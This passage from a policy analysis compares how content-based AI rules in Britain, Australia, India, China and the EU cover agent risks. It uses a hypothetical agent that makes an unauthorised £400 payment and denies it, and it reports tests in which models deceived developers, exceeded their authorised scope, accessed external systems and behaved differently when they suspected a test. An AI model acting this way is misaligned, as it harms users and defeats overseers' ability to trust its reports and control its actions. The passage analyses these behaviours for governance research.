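This arrangement is common. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. Voluntary access has some advantages, because companies may share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector who can punish them. But it also separates Britain's legal powers from its expertise on agents. Ofcom can demand documents and impose fines, but only for the harms in the Online Safety Act. The Institute can study the £400 payment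 in as much depth as it likes if the developer cooperates.

### Australia's standard for generative AI

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 avoids Britain's problem with standalone chatbots because it has a broad residual category, the "designated internet service". This covers most websites and apps that give people access to material online and do not belong to another category, such as social media. A chatbot that serves one user at a time and never searches the web can still fall into this category.

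Australia's Online Safety Act lets industry groups write codes, and lets the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, impose a binding standard if a code is inadequate. The Commissioner rejected the industry's draft for designated internet services in 2023 and issued the Designated Internet Services Standard in June 2024. The standard took effect that December, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

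Two of the standard's categories were written for AI. A "high impact generative AI" service lets people produce material with a machine-learning model and carries more than an immaterial risk of producing "high impact" material, which includes pornography and material so extreme that Australia's classification system would refuse to classify it. A general chatbot can therefore stay out of this category if its safeguards reduce that risk enough. A "model distribution platform" makes machine-learning models available to other people, as Hugging Face does.

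These definitions cover earlier stages of AI development than Britain's do. A site that hosts models has duties even if it never shows anyone an illegal image, and a generative service has duties because of what its model *could* produce. The frontier rules also start with a model's capabilities, but the only capability that matters under this standard is the ability to make certain kinds of material.

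The standard's risk assessment covers how likely people in Australia are to use a service to generate, access, share or store "class 1A" or "class 1B" material. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation, support for terrorism, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B covers other serious material about crime and violence, including instructions for committing crimes, and some material about drugs. After the Commissioner used the standard against a British company whose "nudify" services had produced sexual images of Australian schoolchildren, the company withdrew the services from Australia.

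Instructions for making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system could be class 1 material because they teach someone to commit a crime. Weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber capability are therefore *reachable*, the latter only when the model gives advice. Cyberattacks that a model carries out itself are *excluded*. Large-scale manipulation is reachable only where the material supports terrorism or promotes crime, since ordinary political falsehoods are not class 1 material. Unauthorised action, deception, loss of control and interaction among agents are excluded.

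The company behind the agent that bought the ticket could thus answer every question in the standard truthfully without discovering the payment, because neither the purchase nor the sentence "I made no payment" is class 1 material. The agent would probably be a designated internet service, so the Australian regulator would have authority over it, which the British regulator may not, but would have no relevant question to ask the company.

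### Australia's codes for companion chatbots

Later Australian codes deal with material that adults may lawfully see but children should not. The Commissioner registered the code for designated internet services in September 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance with the user. Their makers must assess the risk that a chatbot will expose children to sexual material or serious violence, or encourage them to harm themselves, and must use age checks or other safeguards that suit the risk.

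The codes address a harm that builds up over a long conversation, so they require companies to consider a chatbot's design as well as its individual messages. In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from such harms.

Assessments under the codes would not reveal the unauthorised payment, even if the agent were a companion chatbot. For example, a teenager's chatbot might use a parent's card to buy itself a premium subscription and then deny it. The company would have to consider whether the chatbot might send the teenager sexual messages, but not whether it might spend money without permission. New South Wales has a broader framework for assessing AI, but it applies to the state's own agencies.

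### India's rules on synthetic content

India regulates online material mainly through Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, which protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, provided that it takes the precautions in the government's intermediary rules. In February 2026 the government added precautions for "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that they seem real.

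A company that offers a tool for making such material must label the material clearly and attach permanent metadata or a similar identifier showing where it came from. An earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least a tenth of an image, but the government dropped that rule. The largest social networks must also have users declare whether their uploads are synthetic, and must take technical steps to check. Routine editing, such as adjusting a photograph's colours, does not trigger these requirements.

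The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing unlawful material. A company has three hours to comply with a court order or government notice, down from 36, and two hours to act on a complaint about intimate images, down from 24. A company that knowingly allows unlawful synthetic material, or fails to act on it, can lose its legal protection and may then have to answer in court for its users' posts as well as its own failure.

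None of these duties to label, check and remove requires a company to investigate what its AI system might do. The duty closest to an assessment requires companies that offer generation tools to use technical measures against certain outputs, including child abuse material, deceptive depictions of real people or events, false documents, and material that helps someone obtain explosives or weapons.

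The new rules would not cover the agent's denial, because it is text and the definition covers only sound and pictures. If the agent had supported its story with a fake image of a bank statement, the ban on false documents might apply to the image, but the payment would still not be covered. The older parts of the rules require intermediaries to handle complaints, so a user could report the missing money that way. But the agent's maker might argue that it is not an intermediary, because the complaint concerns the conduct of its own system rather than that of a user.

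The Indian rules make large-scale manipulation reachable when it uses deepfakes or other false material. They reach weapons of mass destruction less securely, through measures against material about explosives and weapons and through older bans on unlawful content. Offensive cyber capability is reachable when users share malicious code, which the older rules prohibit, but excluded when a model itself attacks a system. The remaining four risks, including deception, are excluded. The older rules prohibit users from knowingly spreading misleading information, but that wording concerns people who mislead other people, so it does not make an agent's deception a named risk.

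### India's non-binding guidelines

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the technology ministry published in November 2025, are much closer to the frontier taxonomies. They list loss of control as a risk and recommend human oversight, including human approval of critical autonomous actions. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and give India's AI Safety Institute a role in research and testing.

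The recommendation on human approval is the only provision described here from the three countries that directly fits the £400 payment. A company that followed it would have to decide which of its agent's actions were critical and, if those included payments, check that a person had approved each one. It would find the unapproved ticket by comparing its payment log with its approval log, whatever the agent had told its user. It would not need to show that anyone had committed a crime or that the agent had produced harmful material.

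The guidelines therefore name unauthorised autonomous action and loss of control, although the binding rules exclude both. But the guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures over new legislation, and they carry no penalties. They also let companies decide what is critical. A firm whose agents handle thousands of transactions a day might consider a £400 purchase trivial. If it required approval only above £1,000, it could follow the recommendation and still miss the purchase.

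## Where are the gaps when the templates are set side by side?

The gaps are mostly in risks from what an AI system does by itself. None of the five content-derived templates names unauthorised action, deception by an AI system, loss of control or interaction among agents. When a template excludes a risk outright, it is always one of these four. But the Chinese and European texts are broad enough that they exclude none of the seven risks on the checklist. Larger collections of AI rules, many of which have no connection to content law, also contain little on some of the same risks.

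The table below collects the grades for China's national standard on generative AI, Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the illegal-content assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act, Australia's Designated Internet Services Standard and India's intermediary rules. It leaves out the EU's AI Act and India's voluntary guidelines because neither derives from content law. "Partly named" means the template names one form of the risk and could cover others. "Partly reachable" means it could cover one form but excludes another.

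The first seven rows are based on the assumption that the law applies to the product. The last two are about whether it applies to an agent that works for a single user without searching the web, and to a model that a developer uses only internally.

| | China | EU (DSA) | Britain | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |
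| Offensive cyber capability | Reachable | Reachable | Partly reachable | Partly reachable | Partly reachable |
| Large-scale manipulation | Reachable | Partly named | Partly named | Partly reachable | Partly reachable |
| Unauthorised autonomous action | Reachable, outside the answer test | Reachable | Partly reachable | Excluded | Excluded |
| Deception | Reachable | Reachable | Partly reachable | Excluded | Excluded |
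| Loss of control | Reachable, outside the answer test | Reachable | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Interaction among many agents | Barely reachable, outside the answer test | Reachable | Partly reachable | Excluded | Excluded |
| *Does it cover a standalone agent?* | Reachable | Partly reachable | Excluded | Reachable | Reachable |
| *Does it cover a model used only internally?* | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

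Of the 35 cells for the seven risks, nine are exclusions, 24 are at least partly reachable, and two are partly named. Both partly named cells concern manipulation. The EU's covers elections and civic discourse, and Britain's covers foreign interference. Platform regulators were already worried about these issues before chatbots arrived.

### The cells that need explaining

China's grades are the most surprising, because its answer test covers only content. Its better grades come from the standard's broader clauses, which assessors check by reviewing documents. On the answer test alone, China would get the same grade as Australia for unauthorised action, loss of control and interaction among agents.

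The EU column is the most open to dispute, because lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the DSA requires OpenAI to assess. If a court ruled that the designation covers only search, the grades for an agent that tidies files or pays bills would change from reachable to excluded, even if the DSA's list of risks stayed the same. The same uncertainty explains the "partly reachable" grade for standalone agents. ChatGPT's own agent might count as a related system, but an agent from a company with no designated service would not.

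Weapons of mass destruction are graded reachable under every template, although no template names them, because someone who wants help with a weapon usually asks for instructions, and instructions are content. This grade overstates the coverage. A company could satisfy a rule about dangerous material by showing that its chatbot refuses to explain explosives, without finding out how much the model helps a trained biologist, which is closer to the risk that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice address.

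Britain's list of offences partly covers several risks that Australia's standard excludes, while Australia's residual category probably covers standalone agents that fall outside the British Act. Combining the two would still leave a large gap, because Britain's extra coverage depends on a person committing an offence. If ministers use their new power to bring standalone agents under the British Act, the grade for those agents will change, but the grade for loss of control probably will not.

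The bottom row is the same across the table because every template applies only to services that people outside the company can use. The templates set different deadlines, but a model that its developer used only for its own research would trigger none of them.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

The five templates are a small sample, chosen because they derive from content law. Schwab and colleagues used a much larger one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions. They wanted to know how jurisdictions govern models built elsewhere, so they left out the United States and China, which host the developers of the most advanced models.

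The researchers found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, usually counting one provision per section. The provisions cover assessing risk, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring certain uses and capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 85 of them are binding and in force. The researchers also recorded 205 confirmed absences, where they completed a search and found nothing.

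In Britain and India, content-derived law supplies most or all of the binding provisions. Twelve of Britain's 44 provisions are binding. All 12 are in the Online Safety Act or the Crime and Policing Act, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Of India's nine relevant documents, only the 2026 amendment to its intermediary rules is binding. Australia has 45 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but its binding ones all apply to particular sectors. The exclusions in the table therefore matter more than they would if each country had a binding AI law alongside its content rules.

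AI governance also relies on older institutions. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 governing bodies. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI, 84 already existed and later gained a formal AI mandate, and 29 have powers that affect AI but no formal mandate for it. Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators.

Definitions also tend to concern what a model produces. Of the 52 definitions the researchers collected of general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, 27 defined "generative AI" and eight defined "general-purpose AI". Eighteen described generative AI by its output without mentioning any feature that makes a model general, such as the ability to do many kinds of task. A drafter who thinks of a model in terms of the text or images it produces has less reason to ask what it might do with access to a bank account.

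Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 concern a capability and 13 concern a harmful outcome. The difference affects when a regulator can act, because a company can test a model for a forbidden capability before release, but a ban on a use is broken only when someone misuses the system. About half of the use prohibitions are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions.

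Loss of control appears in 11 of the provisions on risk assessment, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cyber risks, and 15 for risks to democracy or of manipulating society. Five of the 11 apply before a model's release, all of them from the EU. Another four assign the assessment to a public authority, which monitors from outside after release.

Controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists being shut down, is rarer still. Four of 136 provisions on evaluation call for it, three in the New South Wales AI Assessment Framework and one in India's voluntary guidelines. The New South Wales framework, which is mandatory only for the state's own agencies, also includes questions about whether a system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Another Australian template, the online safety standard, excludes those risks.

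The way the researchers chose their documents probably doesn't explain these low counts. They made an exception to include documents about AI in general if they addressed loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. This exception should have brought more mentions of loss of control into the sample.

### Weapons get no more attention than loss of control

For the most severe risks, the rules in the sample name risks that consist of content no more often than risks that consist of behaviour. If content law were the main reason for the gaps, one would expect the content risks to appear more often. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons appears in 11 provisions on risk assessment, the same number as loss of control. The most direct way to check whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon is "human uplift testing", which measures what a model adds to what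 a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues found it in two provisions and controllability testing in four.

The prohibitions show a similar pattern. Several concern loss of control, one concerns weapons of mass destruction, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Nearly three quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, where almost all the rules on AI are non-binding, so the Emirati prohibitions put little pressure on developers. But they forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, which shows that officials can write such a rule without much difficulty.

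The five templates and the larger sample therefore measure somewhat different things. Content law lets officials ask about weapons, because dangerous instructions are a kind of material, but it helps much less with a disobedient AI agent. Yet few governments have named either risk. Addressing a neglected risk that involves dangerous material requires an official willing to interpret existing rules broadly, while a risk that comes from an agent's behavior may require new rules.

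Schwab and colleagues also trace much of the narrow wording to a different source, data protection. Outside the few provisions on catastrophic risk, duties to assess AI mostly concern fundamental rights and general harm to society. They describe this language as inherited from privacy law, which was not written to examine what a powerful model can do. Even an assessor with no experience of content moderation might miss an unauthorised purchase if they worked from privacy law, because the purchase exposed no personal data.

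Content law is one of several regimes that governments have extended to AI. Of the 382 provisions, 97 come from sector-specific rules: 21 from financial services, 17 from digital services, 12 from criminal law, 11 from elections, 10 from the courts, 9 from children's safety, and the rest from health, cybersecurity and competition. Even if all the provisions on digital services and children's safety counted as content law, they would make up little more than a quarter of the 97. The sample therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of content law from the effect of extending existing regimes in general. Schwab and colleagues present the link between borrowed institutions and narrow coverage as a hypothesis for others to test.

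The study's selection rules could also make content laws look more focused on output than they are. It included technology-neutral laws only if they identified a harm specific to general-purpose AI, such as synthetic media or voice cloning, and expressly covered material or conduct involving AI. Content laws that met this condition probably did so through their rules on AI-generated material. The researchers reran their main findings without the 12 documents that qualified only because they defined a type of AI by its output, and the overall pattern held. That check addresses only part of the problem, because it did not remove the laws included under the rule on technology-neutral wording.

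The EU's strong showing is also somewhat less meaningful than it looks. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to fit them well.

### American documents as a comparison

The United States offers a rough comparison, because its federal government has no general counterpart to the DSA or the Online Safety Act. If inherited content rules caused the gaps elsewhere, one might expect American documents to pay more attention to how AI systems behave. The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with researchers at Georgetown to map a set of mostly American documents, and the results give only limited support to that idea. The most widely covered risks, such as security and privacy, do not mainly concern offensive material, but multi-agent risk was still among the least covered.

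A narrower study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), covers 684 federal documents from the same collection, all with their latest major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It counts how many mention each risk and how many treat it in detail, which generally requires at least a paragraph describing specific measures. These are some of the results closest to the checklist, with a few others for comparison.

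| Risk category | Documents mentioning it | Documents treating it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 10 |
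| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Toxic content is the category closest to a content moderator's traditional work, and AI pursuing its own goals is among the categories closest to loss of control. Each appears in exactly 38 documents, fewer than 6 percent of the total. This complicates the view that governments see offensive material and overlook misbehaving systems, at least for the United States. American lawmakers have limited power to restrict lawful speech, which may help explain why so few documents mention toxic content. But even without a large content regime, they have not written much about AI systems with goals of their own.

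Of the 38 documents on toxic content, 17 describe specific measures, compared with 10 of the 38 on AI pursuing its own goals. Officials may find it easier to write procedures for familiar harms. With numbers this small, though, a few classification errors could account for much of the difference.

Multi-agent risk appears in only nine documents, and only one of those covers it in detail. The MIT researchers and Hung and colleagues both suggest that this may be partly because the risk has no established regulatory category. Its newness may matter at least as much. The collection goes back to 2020, when few organisations had one capable agent, let alone several working together. If an older document leaves out interactions among agents, that is weak evidence that its author was using the wrong legal framework.

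### How far to trust machine-coded counts

A language model classified all the documents in these two American studies. According to CSET, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. Six documents can reveal a model that completely misunderstands the task, but they are too few to estimate its error rate for a category as rare as multi-agent risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses documents collected up to 23 March 2026, describes the results as indicative and notes that a systematic validation study is still under way.

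The original mapping's headline results listed "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative later warned that the model had not applied the category accurately enough for that ranking to be reliable. Hung and colleagues drew on the same classification project, so their results do not independently confirm the larger mapping. Any systematic error in how the model applied a category could appear in both.

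A more basic limit is that the collection covers documents that deal directly with AI and usually leaves out general laws that also affect it. A platform law that never mentioned AI would normally be missing, even if a regulator regularly used it against a chatbot. The American mappings can therefore show what people write when they set out to govern AI, but not how well older content laws cover it.

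Counting documents also gives very different texts equal weight. The federal sample includes bills that never became law, and a mention could be a single sentence in a research plan. A short binding rule requiring every developer to test whether its model could be shut down would count the same as a bill that nobody voted on.

Schwab and colleagues also used language models, but with more human involvement. A model helped with 471 of their 587 records, a researcher then checked every field against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. These checks make their figures more reliable, but a count of provisions still cannot measure how strictly anyone enforces them.

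### An earlier comparison of governments and companies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) found more attention to autonomy in government rules than the later counts might suggest. It compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers went through each document line by line and sorted what they found into 314 detailed risks. They did all the coding by hand because they worried that language models would invent results.

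Companies named more kinds of risk overall than governments did. But rules from all three jurisdictions included "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems", a category for harm that AI might cause through what it controls rather than what it writes. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies discussed this category explicitly.

The *AIR 2024* category is broader than unauthorised action on the checklist. For China, *AIR 2024* relied partly on wording about using generative AI in sensitive areas such as automatic control and critical infrastructure. That wording covers a company's decision to put a model in charge of a dangerous machine, even a deliberate and fully approved one, but it does not specifically mention a model that exceeds its instructions. The same kind of clause therefore counts as naming a risk in *AIR 2024*, while the table above treats unauthorised action as only reachable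 through it.

The comparison with companies has a similar problem. The researchers studied acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, and left out the frameworks that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer could have tested for autonomy before release without mentioning it to customers. The low figure for companies is therefore weak evidence that they ignored the risk.

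A mention in a government document also did not always create a legal duty. *AIR 2024* found 23 broad categories of risk in the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, including those that appeared only in non-binding explanations. Only seven categories came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. The paper dates from before the EU's Code of Practice and China's current national standard, and the American executive order it examined is no longer in force, so it is now mainly useful as history. Its categories, which came from policy documents, were later used in *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark for testing the safety of AI models.

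The most useful result for inherited regimes came from a comparison of China's Interim Measures for generative AI with the policies of two companies they bound, DeepSeek and Baidu. Both companies' policies covered more than 90 percent of the categories in the regulation. They did not explicitly mention advice in heavily regulated industries or autonomous unsafe operation. Instead, the companies' terms made users bear the risks of using the service.

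## Why would a content framework miss an autonomous or deceptive act?

Content rules can miss what an AI system does because their drafters had in mind material that people post, read and report. The argument that this design causes the gaps has six steps:

- Companies assess pieces of output, while an agent may do harm through a sequence of actions.
- Duties begin when a service reaches the public, which leaves out testing and internal use.
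- The rules define harm by listing kinds of material.
- A model passes if a large enough share of its answers is acceptable.
- Evidence comes from complaints and samples, which may not reveal deception.
- The remedies are removal, refusal and labels.

These steps explain fairly well why the British and Australian rules exclude some risks. They explain less about the EU, whose law has much broader wording, and they cannot explain why South Korea left the most severe risks out of a law it wrote specifically for AI.

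### Outputs and actions

An agent's messages may describe only a small part of its work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its demonstration video showed the model formatting a contract, building a game and booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Officials already distinguish between writing and acting. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) tells New South Wales government agencies that "Gen AI creates content. Agents act" and advises them to monitor their agents and keep audit logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) also warns that agents' autonomy and connections to other systems create different risks from those of generative AI.

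The agent that bought a £400 air ticket without permission would have opened an airline's website, chosen a flight, entered the card details and confirmed the purchase. A sample of its answers might not show any of these steps.

An AI agent typically acts by writing text commands for other software to carry out. A company could filter those commands as it filters chat messages, which would stop some obviously malicious ones. But a command to buy a ticket looks the same whether or not the user agreed to the purchase. To tell the difference, an assessor would have to compare the user's instructions with the agent's log and the charge on the card. Companies can do this, but most content rules don't require them to.

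### Problems that appear before launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model would have appeared in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it had also gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

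Those two evaluations closely match the checklist's items on unauthorised autonomous action and deception. None of the five content-derived templates specifically requires either evaluation. OpenAI also cancelled the launch, so the model never became part of a public service to which the content duties could apply.

Some content duties begin before launch. Chinese companies must file a service before they open it to the public, and British and EU companies must assess some major changes before making them. But all these duties depend on a plan to launch something, so they would not apply to a deceptive model that a company kept for its own research.

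Models can also do damage before launch. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Its *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised actions by a model as a risk of internal development as well as of public release.

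The Astra case is good evidence that developers can find such behaviour before release, but weaker evidence about the law's effect. Although OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires such tests, it is unclear whether this influenced the decision. Another company with the same test results might have gone ahead with the release.

### Lists of harm

A closed list of harms makes sense for speech. If a law told companies to reduce "harmful material" without defining it, officials could press them to remove lawful criticism of the government, and cautious companies might remove it on their own. The British Parliament limited this danger by linking most of companies' duties to criminal offences.

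That reason for a closed list applies much less to an agent that spends money or deletes files, because a duty to look for unauthorised payments would not threaten anyone's freedom of expression. But the list of offences also sets the limits of the risk assessment, so closing it to protect speech also excludes conduct that nobody thought to list. The DSA avoids this because Article 34 covers "any" systemic risk.

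### The arithmetic of a pass mark

China's standard is the only one of the five templates with a pass mark, which requires at least 90 percent of 1,000 sampled answers to be acceptable. Suppose that officials applied the same method to an agent's actions, and that the agent did something harmful once in every 10,000 runs. The probability of finding no harmful act in 1,000 random runs would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

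If an agent acts harmfully in one of every 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the behaviour about 90 percent of the time. Even if one harmful act appeared, the agent would score 99.9 percent and pass easily. At a million runs a day, it would commit about 100 harmful acts daily.

A larger sample would solve only part of the problem. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful act, but a 90 percent pass mark would still allow harmful acts in up to 3,000 of those runs. In July 2026 tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That result would meet the Chinese pass mark, because nearly 92 percent of the runs had no such actions.

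An average is easier to defend for text than for actions, because a reader can often ignore a bad answer, while a payment or a deletion takes effect at once and may be hard to reverse.

Rare events are also hard to detect in frontier evaluations, because the same arithmetic applies. Agent tasks can be long and expensive, so 30,000 runs may be impractical. Schwab and colleagues note that outside evaluators say developers give them inconsistent access and only days to work.

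Evaluators can partly get around this by creating situations in which behaviour that is very rare in everyday use becomes more likely. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments, the model took malicious actions up to 12 percent of the time if it was unclear whether it was allowed to use the internet, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At a 12 percent rate, a sample of 20 runs would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one such action.

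These results are hard to interpret, though. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to deceive its developers. It also includes AISI's caveat that the model often considered whether its environment was simulated. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or do things it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt.

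OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects that tests of routine use cannot support general claims about whether a model does what people intend. The sampling example supports this objection, because a low failure rate in ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a model behaves in rare or unusual situations.

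The main advantage of frontier evaluations is that they examine actions. They are not much better at estimating how often a rare act will occur, and they often lack an agreed standard for passing. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the rules in their sample that call for a safety test give no threshold, benchmark or definition of failure. China's standard, by contrast, defines what counts as a pass.

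### Complaints and samples

Complaints work well when the harm is obvious. The law professor whose syllabus disappeared did not need an agent's log to notice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found hundreds of incidents just by reading users' posts on X, so it would be wrong to assume that people rarely notice when an agent oversteps.

Deception makes complaints less reliable. A user whose agent denies making a £400 payment may not discover it until the next bank statement. A user whose agent falsely claims to have tested some software may never find out. And if a model deliberately does badly on its developer's safety tests, users have nothing to complain about, because the model has misled only the developer.

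Samples of answers are also poor at catching a plausible lie. Logs would be more useful, since no agent on METR's list of incidents had effectively erased them.

Poor detection is common outside content law too. Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach. Over half of the others rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself. So a government could ban autonomous deception and still have no reliable way to learn that it had occurred.

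### Removal, refusal and labels

A moderator could delete the agent's message, but that would not refund the ticket it bought. Refusal would not help much either, because the user only asked to compare fares and the agent had no reason to refuse. Labeling the message as AI-generated would be accurate but would not help, and suspending the account would punish the user, who is the victim.

More suitable safeguards would include a spending limit, mandatory user approval for each payment, and ways to interrupt the agent and undo its actions. Most of these have to be in place before the agent starts work.

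Content remedies can fall short even when the harm is the content itself. Discussing Grok's sexualised images, Just Security argues that takedowns, labels and penalties for users come only after a system has produced something harmful. Moderation takes more work as the number of images grows, and the system can still make more. Just Security proposes restricting what the model can generate, which resembles restricting what an agent can do.

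Some content regimes already provide for changes to the system itself. The DSA lets a company change the design of its service, and China's Interim Measures require retraining after a model produces illegal content. These regimes therefore limit remedies less than they limit the risks companies must look for. A company that never identifies unauthorised payments as a risk will have no reason to add an approval step, even though that step would be valid mitigation under the law.

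### Which limits are in the law?

Some of these limits are in binding law, while others come from guidance, technical standards or assessors' habits.

| Limit | Statute or other binding rules | Guidance or technical standards | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing outputs | Australia, India and much of the British regime | China's answer test | EU |
| Starting with public services | All five | None | None |
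| Listing kinds of material | Britain, Australia, India | China's 31 risks | EU |
| Using a pass mark | None | China | None |
| Relying on complaints or samples | None | Britain, China | EU |
| Removing, refusing or labelling | India, and partly Britain and China | Britain's codes | EU |

The EU limits are mostly a matter of habit, because the DSA would let the Commission demand more than companies and scholars have usually discussed. Officials would not need a new law to ask OpenAI how often its agents exceed their instructions, provided that the agents are part of the designated service. The committee behind China's standard could revise it to add a test of actions.

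In Britain, Ofcom could tell companies to consider agents' logs as evidence. But Parliament would have to pass an Act before the assessment could cover an unauthorised purchase that involved no crime, because ministers' new power over AI services does not extend that far.

### Korea's AI law

If inherited content rules were the main cause of the gaps, a law written for AI should have fewer of them. South Korea's AI Framework Act of 2025 is a useful test because it does not extend content law. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only South Korea and the EU had binding, economy-wide duties on AI providers to assess risk. The Korean duties cover both developers and companies that deploy AI, and the rules include a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model.

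Korea therefore avoided several limits of content law. Its rules concern AI systems and how companies build them, and some duties apply before release. But the Act names no catastrophic risk, such as loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Its provisions refer to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights, financial stability and risks that cut across these areas. The Act and its implementing decree also lack a system for reporting serious incidents, although officials were consulting on further rules for the most powerful AI in summer 2026.

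A law may still cover a risk it doesn't name. Under the Korean law, an agent that disabled a power grid could fall under critical infrastructure, even if it acted without permission and misled its operator. The law therefore leaves more room to examine such an agent than the British or Australian rules do. It is good evidence that purpose-built laws can also fail to name severe risks, but not that they exclude those risks.

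Earlier proposals had a similar omission. Kolt argued in the *Washington University Law Review*, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, that American and European plans for regulating AI largely failed to address large-scale harm. The EU has since added duties for the most advanced models, so Korea's omission may also be temporary.

### The New South Wales framework

In New South Wales, by contrast, the inherited framework does cover an AI system's behaviour. The state first required agencies to assess their custom-built AI systems from March 2022. It announced the requirement weeks after the state ombudsman found that Revenue NSW had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts, according to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. In some cases the system had emptied vulnerable people's bank accounts without human oversight.

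The NSW government introduced a redesigned version of its AI framework for agencies in January 2026 (Pollock, 2026, *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*). Agencies must now consider whether they can shut a system down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Schwab and colleagues also found references to limits on self-replication and to "real-time kill switches".

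An agency first answers 16 questions on topics such as how autonomous the system is, what data it uses and what decisions it influences. This takes about 15 minutes, compared with 40 hours or more for the old assessment, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants understanding new AI assessment framework*. The answers automatically produce a risk level, and agencies must refer the riskiest projects to a review committee. A more detailed set of questions is "optional but recommended", according to the framework's official page, Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), which the government has since updated.

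The questions are better than the assessments they are likely to produce. A transport official buying a chatbot has few ways to find out whether the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test, and might simply rely on the developer's assurances. The framework also puts no direct duty on a company that sells agents to the public.

Even so, it shows that an inherited regime can address deception and resistance to shutdown. Its origins in public administration may have helped, because that field has long dealt with officials who exceed their powers or act without proper supervision. The Revenue NSW case also involved an automated system taking money from people's accounts. Officials with that experience would readily ask who had authorised an agent's payment. But the redesign also drew on the EU's AI Act, so at least some of the new questions may have come from rules written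 for AI.

Schwab and colleagues explain that when a government uses an existing reporting system for AI incidents, it usually keeps the old criteria for what must be reported. A company might therefore have no duty to report an AI failure that caused no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. But some officials have adapted the rules they inherited. Israel's money-laundering authority told firms to report suspicions arising from generative AI or deepfakes, and India's cyber-emergency team added AI-assisted attacks to the events that firms must report within six hours.

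### Other explanations for the gaps

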